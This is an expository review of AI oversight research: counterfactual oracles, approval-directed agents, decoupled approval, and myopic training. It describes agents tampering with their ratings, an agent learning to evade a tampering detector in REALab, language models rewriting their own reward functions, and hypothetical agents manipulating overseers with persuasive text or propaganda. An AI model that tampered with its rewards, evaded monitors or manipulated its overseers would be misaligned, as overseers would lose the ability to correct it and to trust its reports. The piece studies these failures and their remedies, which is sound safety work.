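Only erased answers affect the reward, so the oracle does best to answer with E[F | erasure], the value it expects F to have if nobody reads the answer. The answer can't influence F in that case. An answer that persuades its readers to release the oracle brings no reward, because the oracle has already shut down by the time they read it. This holds only if the oracle can't manipulate the automated scoring system.

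Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the design by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If the predictions were erased and nobody saw them, the companies earned 25, 24 and so on down to 0. If the public saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. The network learned only from erased predictions, and its error fell to zero on those but not on published ones.

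For a company that would earn 6 if left alone, the counterfactual oracle predicts 6. Once the prediction is public, the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, so the published figure is 1.8 too low. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions would get more reward by predicting 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 is also 10.5. That prediction would be accurate only because people had read it. The counterfactual oracle is less accurate, but it isn't rewarded for making its predictions come true.

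People who ask for warnings often want to know what would happen if nobody read them. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that someone who asks an oracle about future risks wants self-defeating prophecies. A counterfactual oracle would describe the flood that will happen if nobody hears the warning, and its readers could then build a barrier. In the paper's own variant, answers are erased only in the model the system uses for planning, so real users don't have to lose any. That model then has to be right about what would happen if nobody read the answers.

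The design restricts what people can ask, because the scoring system must be able to find out the true answer during an erasure, when people don't have the oracle's advice. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, the question is whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle has reason to give a useful answer only if people will test the treatment after an erasure, so it can't usefully assess a treatment that people would try only on its recommendation.

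People also can't respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question. The first oracle might predict this and base its answer on what will happen once people have read the second answer, which brings back the influence that the erasure was meant to remove. A commenter on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* feared a similar problem with separately owned oracles. If several groups run their own stock market oracles and erase answers at different times, each oracle learns from days on which the others' published predictions moved the market. The commenter feared that the oracles would eventually learn to make manipulative predictions.

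The post disputes Armstrong and O'Rourke's description of their designs as both safe and useful, because an oracle may predict that a hostile government or AI will take control of its training data, and may give answers that suit that future attacker. Erasing answers doesn't prevent this, because the attacker acts on the scoring system and doesn't need to read anything. Alex Turner objected in the comments that the score comes from a physical machine, which a system might learn to attack. Simple, isolated scoring equipment is harder to attack, but the case for the oracle still depends on keeping it secure.

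### Proposals that someone has to read

The same method can forecast approval by predicting what rating Hugh would give a particular action. During an erasure, Hugh rates the action without seeing the forecast, and a program measures how close the forecast was. The forecast can't influence Hugh, so it can't be self-fulfilling. But Hugh still has to read about the action before he can rate it.

Christiano acknowledged the resulting problem in his later essay on Arbital. A system trained on approval gains from manipulating ratings only when a person sees its proposed actions, whether or not it carries them out. He still expected its proposals to become optimized so that merely seeing them would distort the person's judgement. He noted that some AI safety researchers considered this a "deal-breaker".

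The difficulty remains if Hugh is imaginary. When the original essay reappeared in 2018, a commenter proposed a perfect simulation of Hugh that reads a description of each possible action and turns a dial to show his approval. A search for the highest setting would find a description that brainwashes him. Someone replied that such an action would do harm only when described to Hugh, not when carried out. This is a fair point about a robot, because a string of motor commands that hypnotizes a reader would probably just make the robot twitch.

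The reply is much less reassuring for a question-answering system, where the proposal and the action are the same text, so any text that overpowers the imagined Hugh then goes to a real user. As with the frozen approval model, the system has no control incentive over the real Hugh, but it still has reason to choose words that would overpower him if he read them.

The danger grows with the number of answers the system searches. Suppose one answer in a million distorts Hugh's judgement enough to beat every honest answer. A system that picks the best of 100 random answers has about a 0.01% chance of finding one. A system that searches ten million is almost certain to find one, and a system that composes its answers to score well may need far fewer attempts.

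Designers can limit the search, as in Christiano's proposal to keep the set of options small. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggested a *low-bandwidth oracle*, which may either choose only from a list of answers its designers consider safe or send only messages too short to be dangerous. A yes-or-no answer is unlikely to corrupt anyone, but short messages can become dangerous in combination. Two oracles that send five bits each have only 32 possible messages individually, but 1,024 together. If people can't check the first oracle's message until the second has answered, each oracle may supply half of a harmful message.

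## Decoupled approval: a proof and an experiment

Arthur can learn what unhacked Hugh thinks of HACK only if Hugh sometimes rates actions that Arthur didn't take. In 2020 Uesato and colleagues designed a learning algorithm that meets this requirement. They proved that it removes the incentive to tamper with ratings, under one assumption about how tampering works, and then tested it in a simulated 3D world. To their knowledge, nobody had previously run experiments on tampering incentives in agents controlled by neural networks.

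Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who also worked at DeepMind, illustrated the problem in a newsletter summary of the work with a personal assistant that occasionally asks its user how satisfied she is, writes her answer to a file, and learns from the file. If the assistant ever overwrites the file with top marks, ordinary reinforcement learning makes it more likely to do so again. She could prevent this by rating every action before the assistant takes it, but the assistant has to try far too many actions for her to rate them all.

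### Taking one action and asking about another

*Decoupled approval* lets the agent act without waiting for an answer. At each step, the algorithm does the following:

1. It draws an action *a* at random from its current policy and carries it out.
2. It draws another action *k* from the same policy, independently of *a*, and asks the overseer how good *k* would be in the present situation.
3. It receives a rating of *k*, which the effects of *a* may have corrupted.
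4. It uses this rating to make *k* more or less likely in future. It learns nothing about *a*.

The two actions will sometimes be the same by chance. What matters is that the choice of *a* doesn't affect the choice of *k*.

Suppose an agent has two actions, WORK and TAMPER. The overseer would honestly rate WORK 1 and TAMPER 0, but taking TAMPER adds 5 to whatever rating arrives next.

| | Rating received for WORK | Rating received for TAMPER |
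|---|---|---|
| The agent took WORK | 1 | 0 |
| The agent took TAMPER | 6 | 5 |

An ordinary learner asks only about the action it has just taken, so it sees a 1 for WORK and a 5 for TAMPER, and learns to tamper. A decoupled learner sees ratings for all four combinations of the action taken and the action asked about. If it takes TAMPER half the time, the average rating is 3.5 for WORK and 2.5 for TAMPER. More generally, if it takes TAMPER with probability *q*, the averages are 1 + 5*q* and 5*q*, so WORK's average is always higher by 1.

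### Why the bonus cancels

The proof assumes that corruption is *additive* and *query-independent*, which Shah calls uniform corruption. Tampering may add any amount *c* to the rating, and *c* may depend on the situation the agent's action produced, but not on which action the query was about.

Let δ(*k*) be the overseer's true rating of *k*, and let π(*k*) be the probability that the policy chooses *k*. The algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters in the direction ∇log π(*k*), which makes *k* more likely, by an amount proportional to the rating it receives. On average, the adjustment is proportional to

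E[(δ(*k*) + *c*) ∇log π(*k*)] = E[δ(*k*) ∇log π(*k*)] + E[*c*] × E[∇log π(*k*)].

The last term is a product of two averages because *c* depends on the action taken, and the algorithm drew *k* independently of that action. The second of these averages is zero:

E[∇log π(*k*)] = Σ π(*k*) ∇log π(*k*) = Σ ∇π(*k*) = ∇1 = 0.

The actions' probabilities add up to 1, so a bonus that pushes every action up equally has no effect on average. The remaining term is exactly the adjustment that honest ratings would produce.

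For this to work, the overseer only has to avoid rewarding tampering, as Shah points out, not recognize it. If the assistant asks about overwriting the file, she needs to see that doing so wouldn't make it a better assistant, but she doesn't need to realize that it would corrupt the assistant's training.

The result holds only on average, so a single step can still make tampering more likely. This happens when the agent takes TAMPER and also asks about TAMPER, because it then receives a 5. The bonuses cancel only over many steps. For policies as complicated as neural networks, Uesato and colleagues proved that the average step is in the right direction, but they couldn't prove that learning would end at the policy with the best ratings.

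Overwriting a file doesn't fit the assumption, because it replaces the rating instead of adding to it. Suppose TAMPER sets every rating to 5. WORK's average rating is then 1 − *q* higher than TAMPER's, so its lead shrinks as tampering becomes more common but never reverses. An agent that always tampered would learn nothing, since it would receive the same rating for everything.

### Tampering that favours itself

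The assumption fails more seriously if the bonus of 5 applies only to questions about TAMPER. The average rating is then 1 for WORK and 5*q* for TAMPER, so TAMPER is ahead once the agent takes it more than a fifth of the time. Below that threshold, learning makes tampering rarer. Above it, more tampering brings higher ratings for tampering, which lead to still more tampering. (The formula for when Arthur chooses HACK gives the same threshold, with margins of 1 and 4.)

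Uesato and colleagues call actions like this *self-aggrandizing*. They acknowledge that uniform corruption is too strong an assumption for many real settings, including their own 3D world. They suspect that decoupling would still work if the agent were unlikely enough to choose a self-aggrandizing action at each step, but they leave a rigorous analysis to later work.

A fault in a scoring machine or a good mood might well add the same amount to every rating, but a change in someone's values probably wouldn't. Once the argument in HACK has persuaded Hugh, he thinks highly of hacking in particular, which makes HACK self-aggrandizing.

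Decoupling also gives little protection when Hugh has to read an answer to rate it, because reading the answer can itself corrupt the rating. In the retirement example, a decoupled system might send answer A to the user while asking Hugh about answer C. The line of praise in C would still cheer him up as he read it, so C would still get the higher rating.

### A less obvious way to learn tampering

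Uesato and colleagues also made a decoupled version of *Q-learning*, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value and usually chooses the action with the highest estimate. With Q-learning, drawing the two actions independently at each step isn't enough.

Suppose the bonus is again a uniform 5, and the agent picks its current favourite 90% of the time, both when it acts and when it chooses which action to ask about. Suppose also that TAMPER is the favourite for half of training and WORK for the other half. The agent then asks mostly about TAMPER in the half when most ratings include the bonus, and mostly about WORK in the half when few do. Over all of training, 82% of the ratings for TAMPER include the bonus, but only 18% of those for WORK do. The average rating is therefore 4.1 for TAMPER and 1.9 for WORK.

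This is *confounding*. The action taken doesn't influence the question, but both depend on the same changing policy. The remedy is to give more weight to ratings of actions the agent was unlikely to ask about. Both halves of training then count equally for each action, and the averages become 3.5 for WORK and 2.5 for TAMPER, which restores WORK's lead of 1.

In a test with two actions and a bonus of 10, Uesato and colleagues ran each version of Q-learning 100 times from random starting estimates. With the correction, the agent preferred the right action for more than 80% of the training in 98 runs. Without the correction it did so in 15 runs, and without decoupling it did so in none. The causal diagrams used to find control incentives would not show this difference by themselves, because the agent receives the same kind of feedback with or without the correction, and the incentive comes from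 how the algorithm learns from that feedback.

The version in the proof is a *policy gradient* method, meaning it adjusts the policy directly, and it doesn't need the correction. Uesato and colleagues tried it on 1,000 randomly generated problems, each with ten situations and four actions, in which corruption could outweigh the true ratings. They counted a run as a success if the agent earned at least 80% as much true reward as the agent that supplied the ratings. The decoupled method succeeded on every problem, while the same method without decoupling succeeded on 35%.

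### Apples and blocks

The main experiment used REALab, a simulated 3D world in which ratings pass through physical objects that the agent can move. Each rating is stored in a *register*, a pair of blocks whose distance apart represents a number. The agent learns from that number, so it can change its rating by pushing or throwing a block. Moving one block corrupts only the next rating, while moving the other corrupts all later ratings.

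In a task called Unlock Door, the agent has to collect apples within a fixed time. Small apples in a large room are worth 1 each. A large apple worth 10 lies behind a door, which opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small apples first.

Uesato and colleagues used a neural network as the overseer, rather than people. The network came from an agent they had first trained on *secure* rewards, which the agent received directly and couldn't corrupt. For each action, the network estimated how much more total reward it would bring than the average action, and that estimate was the rating. The network wasn't trained to penalize tampering.

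An episode counted as tampering if the number in the register ever differed from the true value by more than 10. The results are averages over two training runs per method, and the researchers evaluated the trained agents over 5,000 episodes. The *return* is the total value of the apples the agent collected.

| Method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
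| Ordinary reinforcement learning with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Myopic approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning without the correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Myopic approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with secure rewards had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate is a reasonable estimate of how often an agent moves them by accident. The decoupled policy gradient agent tampered no more often. The ordinary agent tampered in most episodes and collected almost no apples.

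The myopic approval agents learned only from the present step's rating, but that rating was for the action they had just taken. They tampered much less than the ordinary agent, although myopia may not explain the whole difference, because they also learned from an overseer that already knew how to do the task. The effect of decoupling is easier to isolate. Decoupling cut tampering from 26% to 12% with Q-learning and from 18% to 6% with the policy gradient method. These reductions are probably real, because tampering rates differed by less than three percentage points between the two training runs of each approval method, but two runs are very few.

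The myopic agents collected apples until they came across a register, threw it to get a high rating, and went back to collecting apples. They had no reason to look for registers because they didn't take later ratings into account. Myopic training might therefore be enough when opportunities to tamper are far from the agent's normal path. It would be less reliable if each action were a broad instruction, such as "get this project finished", since following one instruction could include finding a register and tampering with it.

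The result was different on another task, Seek-Avoid, where the researchers trained the overseer network to avoid tampering. All the approval agents, with or without decoupling, tampered in only 1% to 3% of episodes, compared with 68% for ordinary reinforcement learning. A disapproving overseer may therefore have been enough to keep tampering rare on this task. When the researchers used an overseer that was indifferent to tampering, both the overseer and the agents trained on its ratings often tampered. An agent with no incentive to corrupt its ratings can still disturb the registers if its overseer approves of actions that happen to do so.

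### Why the detector failed

A more obvious remedy is to detect tampering and punish it. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to recognize tampering from labelled examples. They subtracted a penalty from the agent's reward in proportion to the predicted probability of tampering, and ended the episode if that probability exceeded one half.

At first, the detector seemed to work very well. When the researchers tested it on an ordinary agent it hadn't seen before, it caught every episode with tampering. When they added it to the agent with secure rewards, tampering fell from 6% to 2% and the agent still collected plenty of apples.

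But an agent that could gain from tampering eventually learned to evade the detector. The ordinary agent moved one block to the desired position. The agent trained with the detector instead spun between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time. It tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% of episodes it did so without triggering the detector's cutoff.

The penalty made detectable tampering less rewarding but did not change the reward for undetected tampering, so training favoured tampering that the detector missed. Uesato and colleagues recommended combining detectors with decoupling, which would leave undetected tampering unrewarded. Developers could also keep a detector out of training and use it only to decide whether to release a system, since training would not then have taught the system to evade it.

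### What the experiment leaves untested

The overseer in Unlock Door was a network that could already do the task and could rate any action instantly at each of roughly 100 million steps. People are slower and make mistakes, and Uesato and colleagues left open how to obtain accurate approval from them. A later paper, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), suggests that the accuracy of approval matters, because agents trained with a learned overseer were not observed cheating but did much less of the intended task.

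Decoupling makes the overseer's job harder in one respect. If the agent carries out *a* but asks about *k*, the overseer has to imagine what *k* would have led to.

Shah raised a different concern, that REALab puts the blocks back at the start of each episode, whereas an agent that rewrites its reward function in the real world may corrupt all its later training. Decoupling removes the reinforcement for tampering, but an agent that learns by trial and error might still try it once. This is tolerable if each attempt does little damage, but decoupling isn't enough if even one attempt is unacceptable. Shah thought that an agent that reasons about its options before trying them might never tamper if it had no incentive to.

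### Later experiments

In 2020 Uesato and colleagues could treat tampering as mainly a problem for more capable systems, but language models have since done it in experiments. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews work by Denison and colleagues (2024), who trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat on. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward functions without having been trained to. They did so in less than 1% of trials, and the training was artificial, but further training against cheating didn't eliminate the behaviour.

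Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the Unlock Door experiment or a test of decoupled approval with human raters. In some of the closest later work, Farquhar and colleagues rated an action by letting a frozen copy of an agent finish the task, and found that reward hacking returned.

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested a remedy that doesn't require an overseer to answer questions during training. When the agent has a surprising experience, the algorithm trains two temporary copies of it, one that learns from the experience and one that doesn't. It scores both copies using the agent's present estimate of what is valuable, and discards the experience if the copy that learned from it scores lower. This turns the older idea of judging plans by the present reward function into a practical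 training method. In four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, the agents did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. But the method needs some initial data without any cheating, so that the agent's first estimates reflect the intended task. For the grid worlds, the researchers collected this data in versions they built so that cheating was impossible.

The nearest experiment with language models is in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025), which trained two small models to answer questions and then grade their answers from 0 to 1. In one version of the training, the grade was the reward. In another, the models still graded themselves, but the reward came from an external measure of accuracy. On a summarization task, the average grade exceeded the average accuracy by about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and by about 0.55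 when it wasn't.

The external measure was secure, so this experiment shows the benefit of putting the reward out of the model's reach. It does not show whether decoupling helps when the model can still corrupt the rating. The remaining gap of 0.55 probably reflects ordinary overconfidence. Africa and Ting warned that a more capable model might also inflate its grades for reasons unrelated to the immediate reward, such as to persuade its developers to deploy it.

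## Whether long-range goals return through the ratings

If decoupling works and every rating Arthur learns from is Hugh's honest opinion, Arthur gains nothing by corrupting the ratings. But it may still acquire long-range aims from them, as it would if Hugh approved of whatever keeps a ten-year project going. How serious this problem is depends on how much of the future Hugh has to consider for his ratings to be useful.

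### What a useful rating contains

In Christiano's bridge example, ratings that only identified the best action led Arthur to risk a collapse, because they didn't reflect that one mistake wastes a few minutes and the other kills people. Ratings that reflect the value of each possible outcome avoid this problem.

Hugh can then decide how much risk to allow. Suppose he gives 1 to a safe crossing, 0 to a collapse and *d* to a detour. If the chance of collapse is *q*, crossing has an expected rating of 1 − *q*, so Arthur crosses only when *q* is below 1 − *d*. If Hugh rates the detour 0.995, Arthur crosses only when the risk is below 0.5%. To limit the risk to one in a million, Hugh would have to rate the detour 0.999999, and a learned approval model would have to distinguish that rating from 1. He could instead set the same limit by keeping the detour at 0.995 and rating a collapse −4,999.

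Either way, the ratings have to measure how much worse one future is than another. Hugh has to estimate each action's consequences, and the approval model has to predict those estimates.

### The weaker of agent and overseer

Christiano accepted that Hugh's judgement therefore limits the agent, as with an Arthur that plays only the chess moves Hugh thinks good.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, built almost exactly this chess player, though their purpose was to test how well a neural network can approximate a search algorithm. The overseer was Stockfish, a very strong chess program that searches many moves ahead. It rated every legal move in positions from 10 million human games by estimating the chance of winning after that move, producing about 15 billion ratings. The researchers trained a network to predict these ratings, then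 had it play the move with the highest expected rating, without searching ahead itself.

The network played at grandmaster level in fast games against people. In a tournament between programs, it reached an Elo rating (the usual measure of chess strength) of 2299, while the version of Stockfish that supplied its ratings reached 2711. At that gap, the weaker player can expect about 9% of the points. Ruoss and colleagues saw a safety benefit in this limit, because a system trained this way is unlikely to do much better than its rater and so unlikely to develop surprising new abilities.

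Unlike chess, most work people want AI to do has no existing superhuman rater. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, drew a comparison with AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. Its developers only had to write a simple rule that rewarded winning. Rating each move would have required them to understand the advantages of AlphaGo's moves before it could learn to play them, which Ngo thought would have delayed the program by years or decades.

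David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton have a similar complaint about language models. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) quotes their view that training usually relies on "human prejudgement". An expert scores an action without waiting to see its results, so the score isn't grounded in what happens. *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* gives the example of an AI inventing new nanotechnology that considers a line of research whose very name means nothing to Hugh, its overseer. The Hugh that the AI imagines can't evaluate the idea any better than the real one.

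One way to ease the burden is to wait. Ngo imagined an agent that sends an email. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the overseer can shrug, give it 0, and reward the agent later if a good reply arrives. With myopic training, the overseer has to judge the email now. The overseer could also watch the whole exchange before rating any of it, an arrangement Ngo called "semi-myopia". But an agent whose first ten messages win the overseer over would then get better ratings for all ten, which brings back the reason to manipulate that myopic training was supposed to remove. (Christiano's main answer to the limit was to strengthen the overseer, including with help from other AI systems.)

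### Ngo's objection

In 2020 Ngo argued that myopic training makes the overseer's job much harder without clearly making the agent safer. Ngo reasoned that a myopically trained agent never connects an action with its later results, so the rating must already include them. To train an agent that can compete with others at achieving things in the world, the overseer has to rate actions by how much they contribute to valuable outcomes. Gaining power contributes to almost every kind of valuable outcome, so on this argument an overseer who wants results will approve of it, and the agent will learn to gain power.

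Ngo's example was an overseer who wants berries. Suppose Arthur works for two days. On the first day it can pick berries by hand or spend the day fencing off the common field so that nobody else can pick there. If later baskets count for 0.9 as much as present ones, the two plans compare as follows:

| Arthur's action on day 1 | Baskets on day 1 | Baskets on day 2 | Long-term value |
|---|---|---|---|
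| Pick by hand | 2 | 2 | 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8 |
| Fence off the field | 0 | 6 | 0 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 |

An agent that maximizes its total reward, measured in baskets, fences off the field. If Hugh cares only about berries and understands the situation, he rates picking at 3.8 and fencing at 5.4. The approval-directed agent then also fences off the field, even though it considers only the rating of its current action.

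### Turning ratings into rewards

Ngo also pointed out that the match between the two agents extends beyond the berry example. For any set of ratings, some reward function makes the same actions best for an agent that plans ahead.

The proof starts from the standard definition of long-term value in reinforcement learning. Let *s* be the present situation, *a* an action, and *s*′ the situation that follows. If the agent acts as well as possible from then on, the long-term value of *a* is

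Q(*s*, *a*) = R(*s*, *a*) + γ max Q(*s*′, *a*′).

R is the immediate reward, γ is the discount factor, and the last term uses the best action *a*′ available in the next situation. Now let M(*s*, *a*) be Hugh's rating. Putting M in place of Q and solving for R gives

R(*s*, *a*) = M(*s*, *a*) − γ max M(*s*′, *a*′).

For an agent that receives this R and plans ahead, M satisfies the equation for long-term value, and it is the only solution. Suppose there were a second solution, and let D be the largest difference between it and M. The rewards are the same for both, so only the discounted last term can differ, and it differs by at most γD. D therefore can't be larger than γD, and since γ is less than 1, D must be 0. The long-term value of each action is exactly Hugh's rating, so both agents prefer the same actions.

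In the berry example, the formula gives picking a reward of 3.8 − 0.9 × 2 = 2 and fencing a reward of 5.4 − 0.9 × 6 = 0, which match the number of baskets each yields on the first day. Nothing follows the second day, so the rewards for that day equal the ratings.

Xu uses the same conversion in a more general setting, where chance affects what happens next, so the last term becomes an average. *From r to Q\** (2024) proves that rewards and long-term values also match one to one when a language model writes text piece by piece, so the result covers question-answering systems. If the episode ends after one complete answer, there is no next situation, so the rating equals the reward.

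The conversion assumes the agent can't influence the feedback. If it can raise its scores at certain moments, a reward maximizer has reason to seek those moments out, while a myopic agent, like those in REALab, does not. Ngo accepted this difference but doubted it would matter much in practice. With basic precautions, an agent is unlikely to find a way into its own training code by accident. An agent that does get in probably did so on purpose, and developers would need to know where that intention came from.

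### What the conversion leaves open

The formula works for any ratings. Suppose Hugh thinks it wrong to shut his neighbours out and rates fencing 1 instead of 5.4. The corresponding reward is 1 − 0.9 × 6 = −4.4. An agent that plans ahead then expects −4.4 + 0.9 × 6 = 1 from fencing and 3.8 from picking, so it picks berries by hand, as the approval-directed agent does.

The existence of a matching reward therefore doesn't make an agent dangerous. Alex Turner, who has studied why reward maximizers tend to seek power, said that otherwise the argument would also show that harmless programs are dangerous. If a program assigns every action a random score and takes the highest-scoring one, the formula gives a reward function that the program maximizes perfectly, but nobody would expect the program to seek power. Turner thinks any argument about approval has to depend on how people decide what to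 approve of.

The matching reward also need not describe a goal in the ordinary sense, because it can attach to an action regardless of the outcome. Suppose Hugh rates telling the truth 1 and telling a harmless lie 0, and both leave the world in the same state. A reward that depends only on the resulting state would be the same for both, but the formula gives the truthful act a higher reward.

Ngo answered that a reward can discourage unauthorized power as well as a rating can, provided the overseer is equally good at noticing it. This is correct, but the berry example suggests that the reward may be harder to get right. Hugh can discourage fencing by rating it below picking. With rewards, he needs a penalty that outweighs everything the agent will later gain from the fence. A penalty of 1 basket still leaves fencing ahead by 4.4 to 3.8, and the penalty must exceed 1.6 baskets to change the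 agent's choice. If Hugh underestimates the harvest from the fenced field, he may set the penalty too low.

However, the advantage applies only to actions Hugh would reject no matter what they achieved. He still has to predict the results of acceptable actions to choose well among them.

### Small errors in ratings and in goals

Rohin Shah agreed with much of Ngo's argument, including that rating actions is a serious handicap and that perfect ratings could be converted into perfect rewards. But he defended myopic training for cases where feedback is imperfect. He argued that a small error in a reward can make a catastrophe the best option, while a small error in approval is unlikely to. Most simple rewards give an agent reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, because both help it collect more reward. Approval has this effect only if the overseer thinks those actions are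 right.

Shah's example was a program that learned to play a boat-racing game with the game's score as its reward. It steered the boat in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race. A person rating each action would not have approved of the circling. Shah conceded that a person assigning rewards by hand would probably have prevented it too, so part of the problem was that the reward was automatic. But he thought people are generally better at judging actions than at assigning rewards.

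Ngo accepted this for tasks where people already know what the agent should do, as in a boat race, but expected it to fail for agents that invent new strategies. People don't know the value of an unfamiliar action, so they would have to predict its outcome and judge that. Shah replied that people often judge actions without predicting their outcomes. For example, most people reject killing one patient to save five others with the organs, and he doubted that they reach this view by adding up consequences. He also expected the overseer to be more capable than the agent, so the agent would have few strategies that the overseer couldn't have thought of. Both agreed that they mainly disagreed about whether people can give useful approval without estimating consequences.

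The mathematics gives Shah's argument only limited support. Xu gives the standard result that if every reward is wrong by up to ε, the long-term value of an action can be wrong by up to ε/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.99, an error of 0.01 per step can grow to 1. Errors in ratings don't grow this way, so if each rating is wrong by up to 0.01, the approval-directed agent loses at most 0.02 by Hugh's true standard in any single decision. But it can lose that much at every step, which makes the worst possible total loss the same for both agents. A person is also likely to make larger errors when estimating the value of a whole future than when scoring a single result.

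Shah's claim therefore depends on the kinds of errors people make. Xu's main point is that when two actions are tied for best, an arbitrarily small change in the rewards can switch the agent from one to the other. This is harmless if the two really are equally good, but an honest answer and a persuasive falsehood can look equally good to a tired rater. Xu uses the theory to explain an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2024), in which models trained on human ratings shifted from truthful answers to persuasive but misleading ones.

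### Does approval fail gracefully?

Christiano makes a similar argument when he predicts that an apathetic Hugh would make Arthur listless rather than hostile. According to the essay on Arbital, Hugh would soon notice the problem unless he had deliberately approved of actions that hid it.

The chess network of Ruoss and colleagues is a real example of a listless agent. Stockfish gave every move that led to a forced checkmate the same rating of 100%, however long the checkmate would take. In an overwhelmingly winning position, several moves therefore had the top rating, and nothing in the ratings favored the quickest. The network sometimes switched between winning plans without completing one, and occasionally drew or even lost as a result. The researchers noticed the problem and had Stockfish choose the move in such positions. The failure was mild and easy to see, as Christiano predicted,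 although the same behavior would be more harmful in an agent flying a plane.

In a later essay on Arbital, Christiano argued that agents of this kind can tolerate large errors in their picture of what people want. Even a very rough model of people is enough to predict that they don't approve of being killed. He compared the right behaviour to the centre of a large crater. An agent that lands anywhere in the crater will ask the user what to do and avoid manipulating them, and the user's answers will guide it toward the centre.

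Yudkowsky objected that a system might explain people's choices with a general rule, for example that they approve of whatever maximizes a certain quantity. If the system got the quantity slightly wrong, it might predict that people would approve of an action that killed them. Christiano replied that this would be an obviously bad prediction, and that a system good at prediction should notice that it was at least doubtful.

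Ryan Carey, who later co-wrote *Agent Incentives*, made what is probably the better objection. Most actions that resemble ordinary human behaviour may well be safe, but an agent that searches for the highest predicted rating doesn't pick a typical action. The more actions it compares, the more likely it is to find one whose predicted rating is far too high. The same problem arises if Hugh is apathetic and approves of anything that looks fine at a glance. A weak agent will then do something dull, but a strong one may find a harmful action that looks better than any honest one.

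Whether the agent fails gracefully therefore depends on how hard it searches as well as on how Hugh rates actions. Christiano's argument is most convincing when the agent chooses from a short list of ordinary actions.

### Do separate judgements add up to a dangerous plan?

Turner gave another reason for optimism. An agent rewarded for giving Turner a fun day might take over the world to secure the reward. An agent that takes the actions Turner expects to lead to a fun day would need Turner's approval for every step of the takeover, so many mostly separate judgements would have to go wrong in the same direction. Turner thought this was possible but was not convinced it would happen, and considered short-term manipulation more likely than a long-term bid for power.

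Ngo replied that the judgements aren't separate, because the overseer asks each time whether the action will lead to a fun day. Suppose a takeover needs 20 steps and Hugh has a 10% chance of wrongly approving each one. If his errors are independent, the chance that he approves all 20 is one in 10²⁰. If they all come from one mistaken belief, such as that the agent needs more computers to do its job, the chance is 10%.

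Which case is closer to the truth depends on how Hugh judges. If he asks only whether each step serves the plan, one false belief about the plan affects every rating. If he also has firm views about the steps themselves, such as that an assistant shouldn't open other people's accounts, the steps must also be consistent with those views to get high ratings.

Ngo also argued that an overseer who looks far enough ahead to give useful ratings may be manipulated by what he foresees. Suppose developers train an agent to write a bestselling novel and, as a precaution, have it submit one paragraph at a time. The agent plans a novel that contains pro-AI propaganda. To rate the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book, perhaps by running a copy of the agent to the end and reading the result. The propaganda persuades him, so he rates the first paragraph a little higher. Training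 then rewards the agent for the manipulation and makes it more likely to plan such books, even though later scores are never counted.

The overseer might predict the book well enough to judge its opening but too roughly to reproduce the propaganda. Ngo doubted that this would be common. An overseer supervising the building of a rocket has to know months ahead which nuts and bolts it will need, and Ngo thought persuasion generally depends less on exact details than engineering does, so an overseer who can foresee the bolts can probably foresee the propaganda too. This argument seems too pessimistic about work that people can divide into parts with clear specifications, since an engineer can approve a bolt without imagining everything the builder will later say. It is more convincing for novels, speeches and political advice, whose value lies in their effect on an audience that includes the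 overseer.

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, thought training by imitation would avoid the problem. The overseer writes his own answer, and the training measures how close the system's answer comes to it. He never has to judge the consequences of the system's answer, so the system gains nothing from an answer that would sway him. Ngo considered this a reasonable exception but doubted that imitation could compete with other methods.

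### Myopic training and myopic cognition

Myopic training is a way of scoring a system, and Ngo argued that there is little reason to expect it to produce *myopic cognition*, in which the system's reasoning gives no weight to effects beyond the present step. To predict that Hugh will rate fencing 5.4, it helps an agent to work out how many berries the fenced field will yield tomorrow. The more the ratings depend on later effects, the more useful it is to plan ahead. Shah agreed, and didn't count myopic cognition among the main benefits of myopic training.

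Planning ahead to predict a rating is still different from wanting the result. An agent could forecast the harvest only because Hugh cares about it, and stop if he stopped caring. Another agent, trained on the same ratings, could come to care about the harvest itself. As long as Hugh's ratings follow the harvest, both agents make the same choices and receive the same scores, so we can't tell from the scores which one training has produced.

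A system that makes one decision at a time can still act with considerable foresight. Ruoss and colleagues trained a chess network only on ratings of single moves, yet it solved 95% of 10,000 puzzles, each of which required a correct sequence of moves. The foresight came from Stockfish, which had searched ahead to produce the ratings. Ruoss and colleagues didn't examine whether the network had learned to look ahead internally or only to recognize promising positions.

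Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for such reasoning inside another chess program, Leela Chess Zero. They used only its neural network, which proposes a move from a single position, without the search that normally accompanies it. They collected about 22,500 puzzles that the network could solve and a weaker version could not. For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered position, ran the network on both positions, and copied its internal values for one square from the altered run into the original run.

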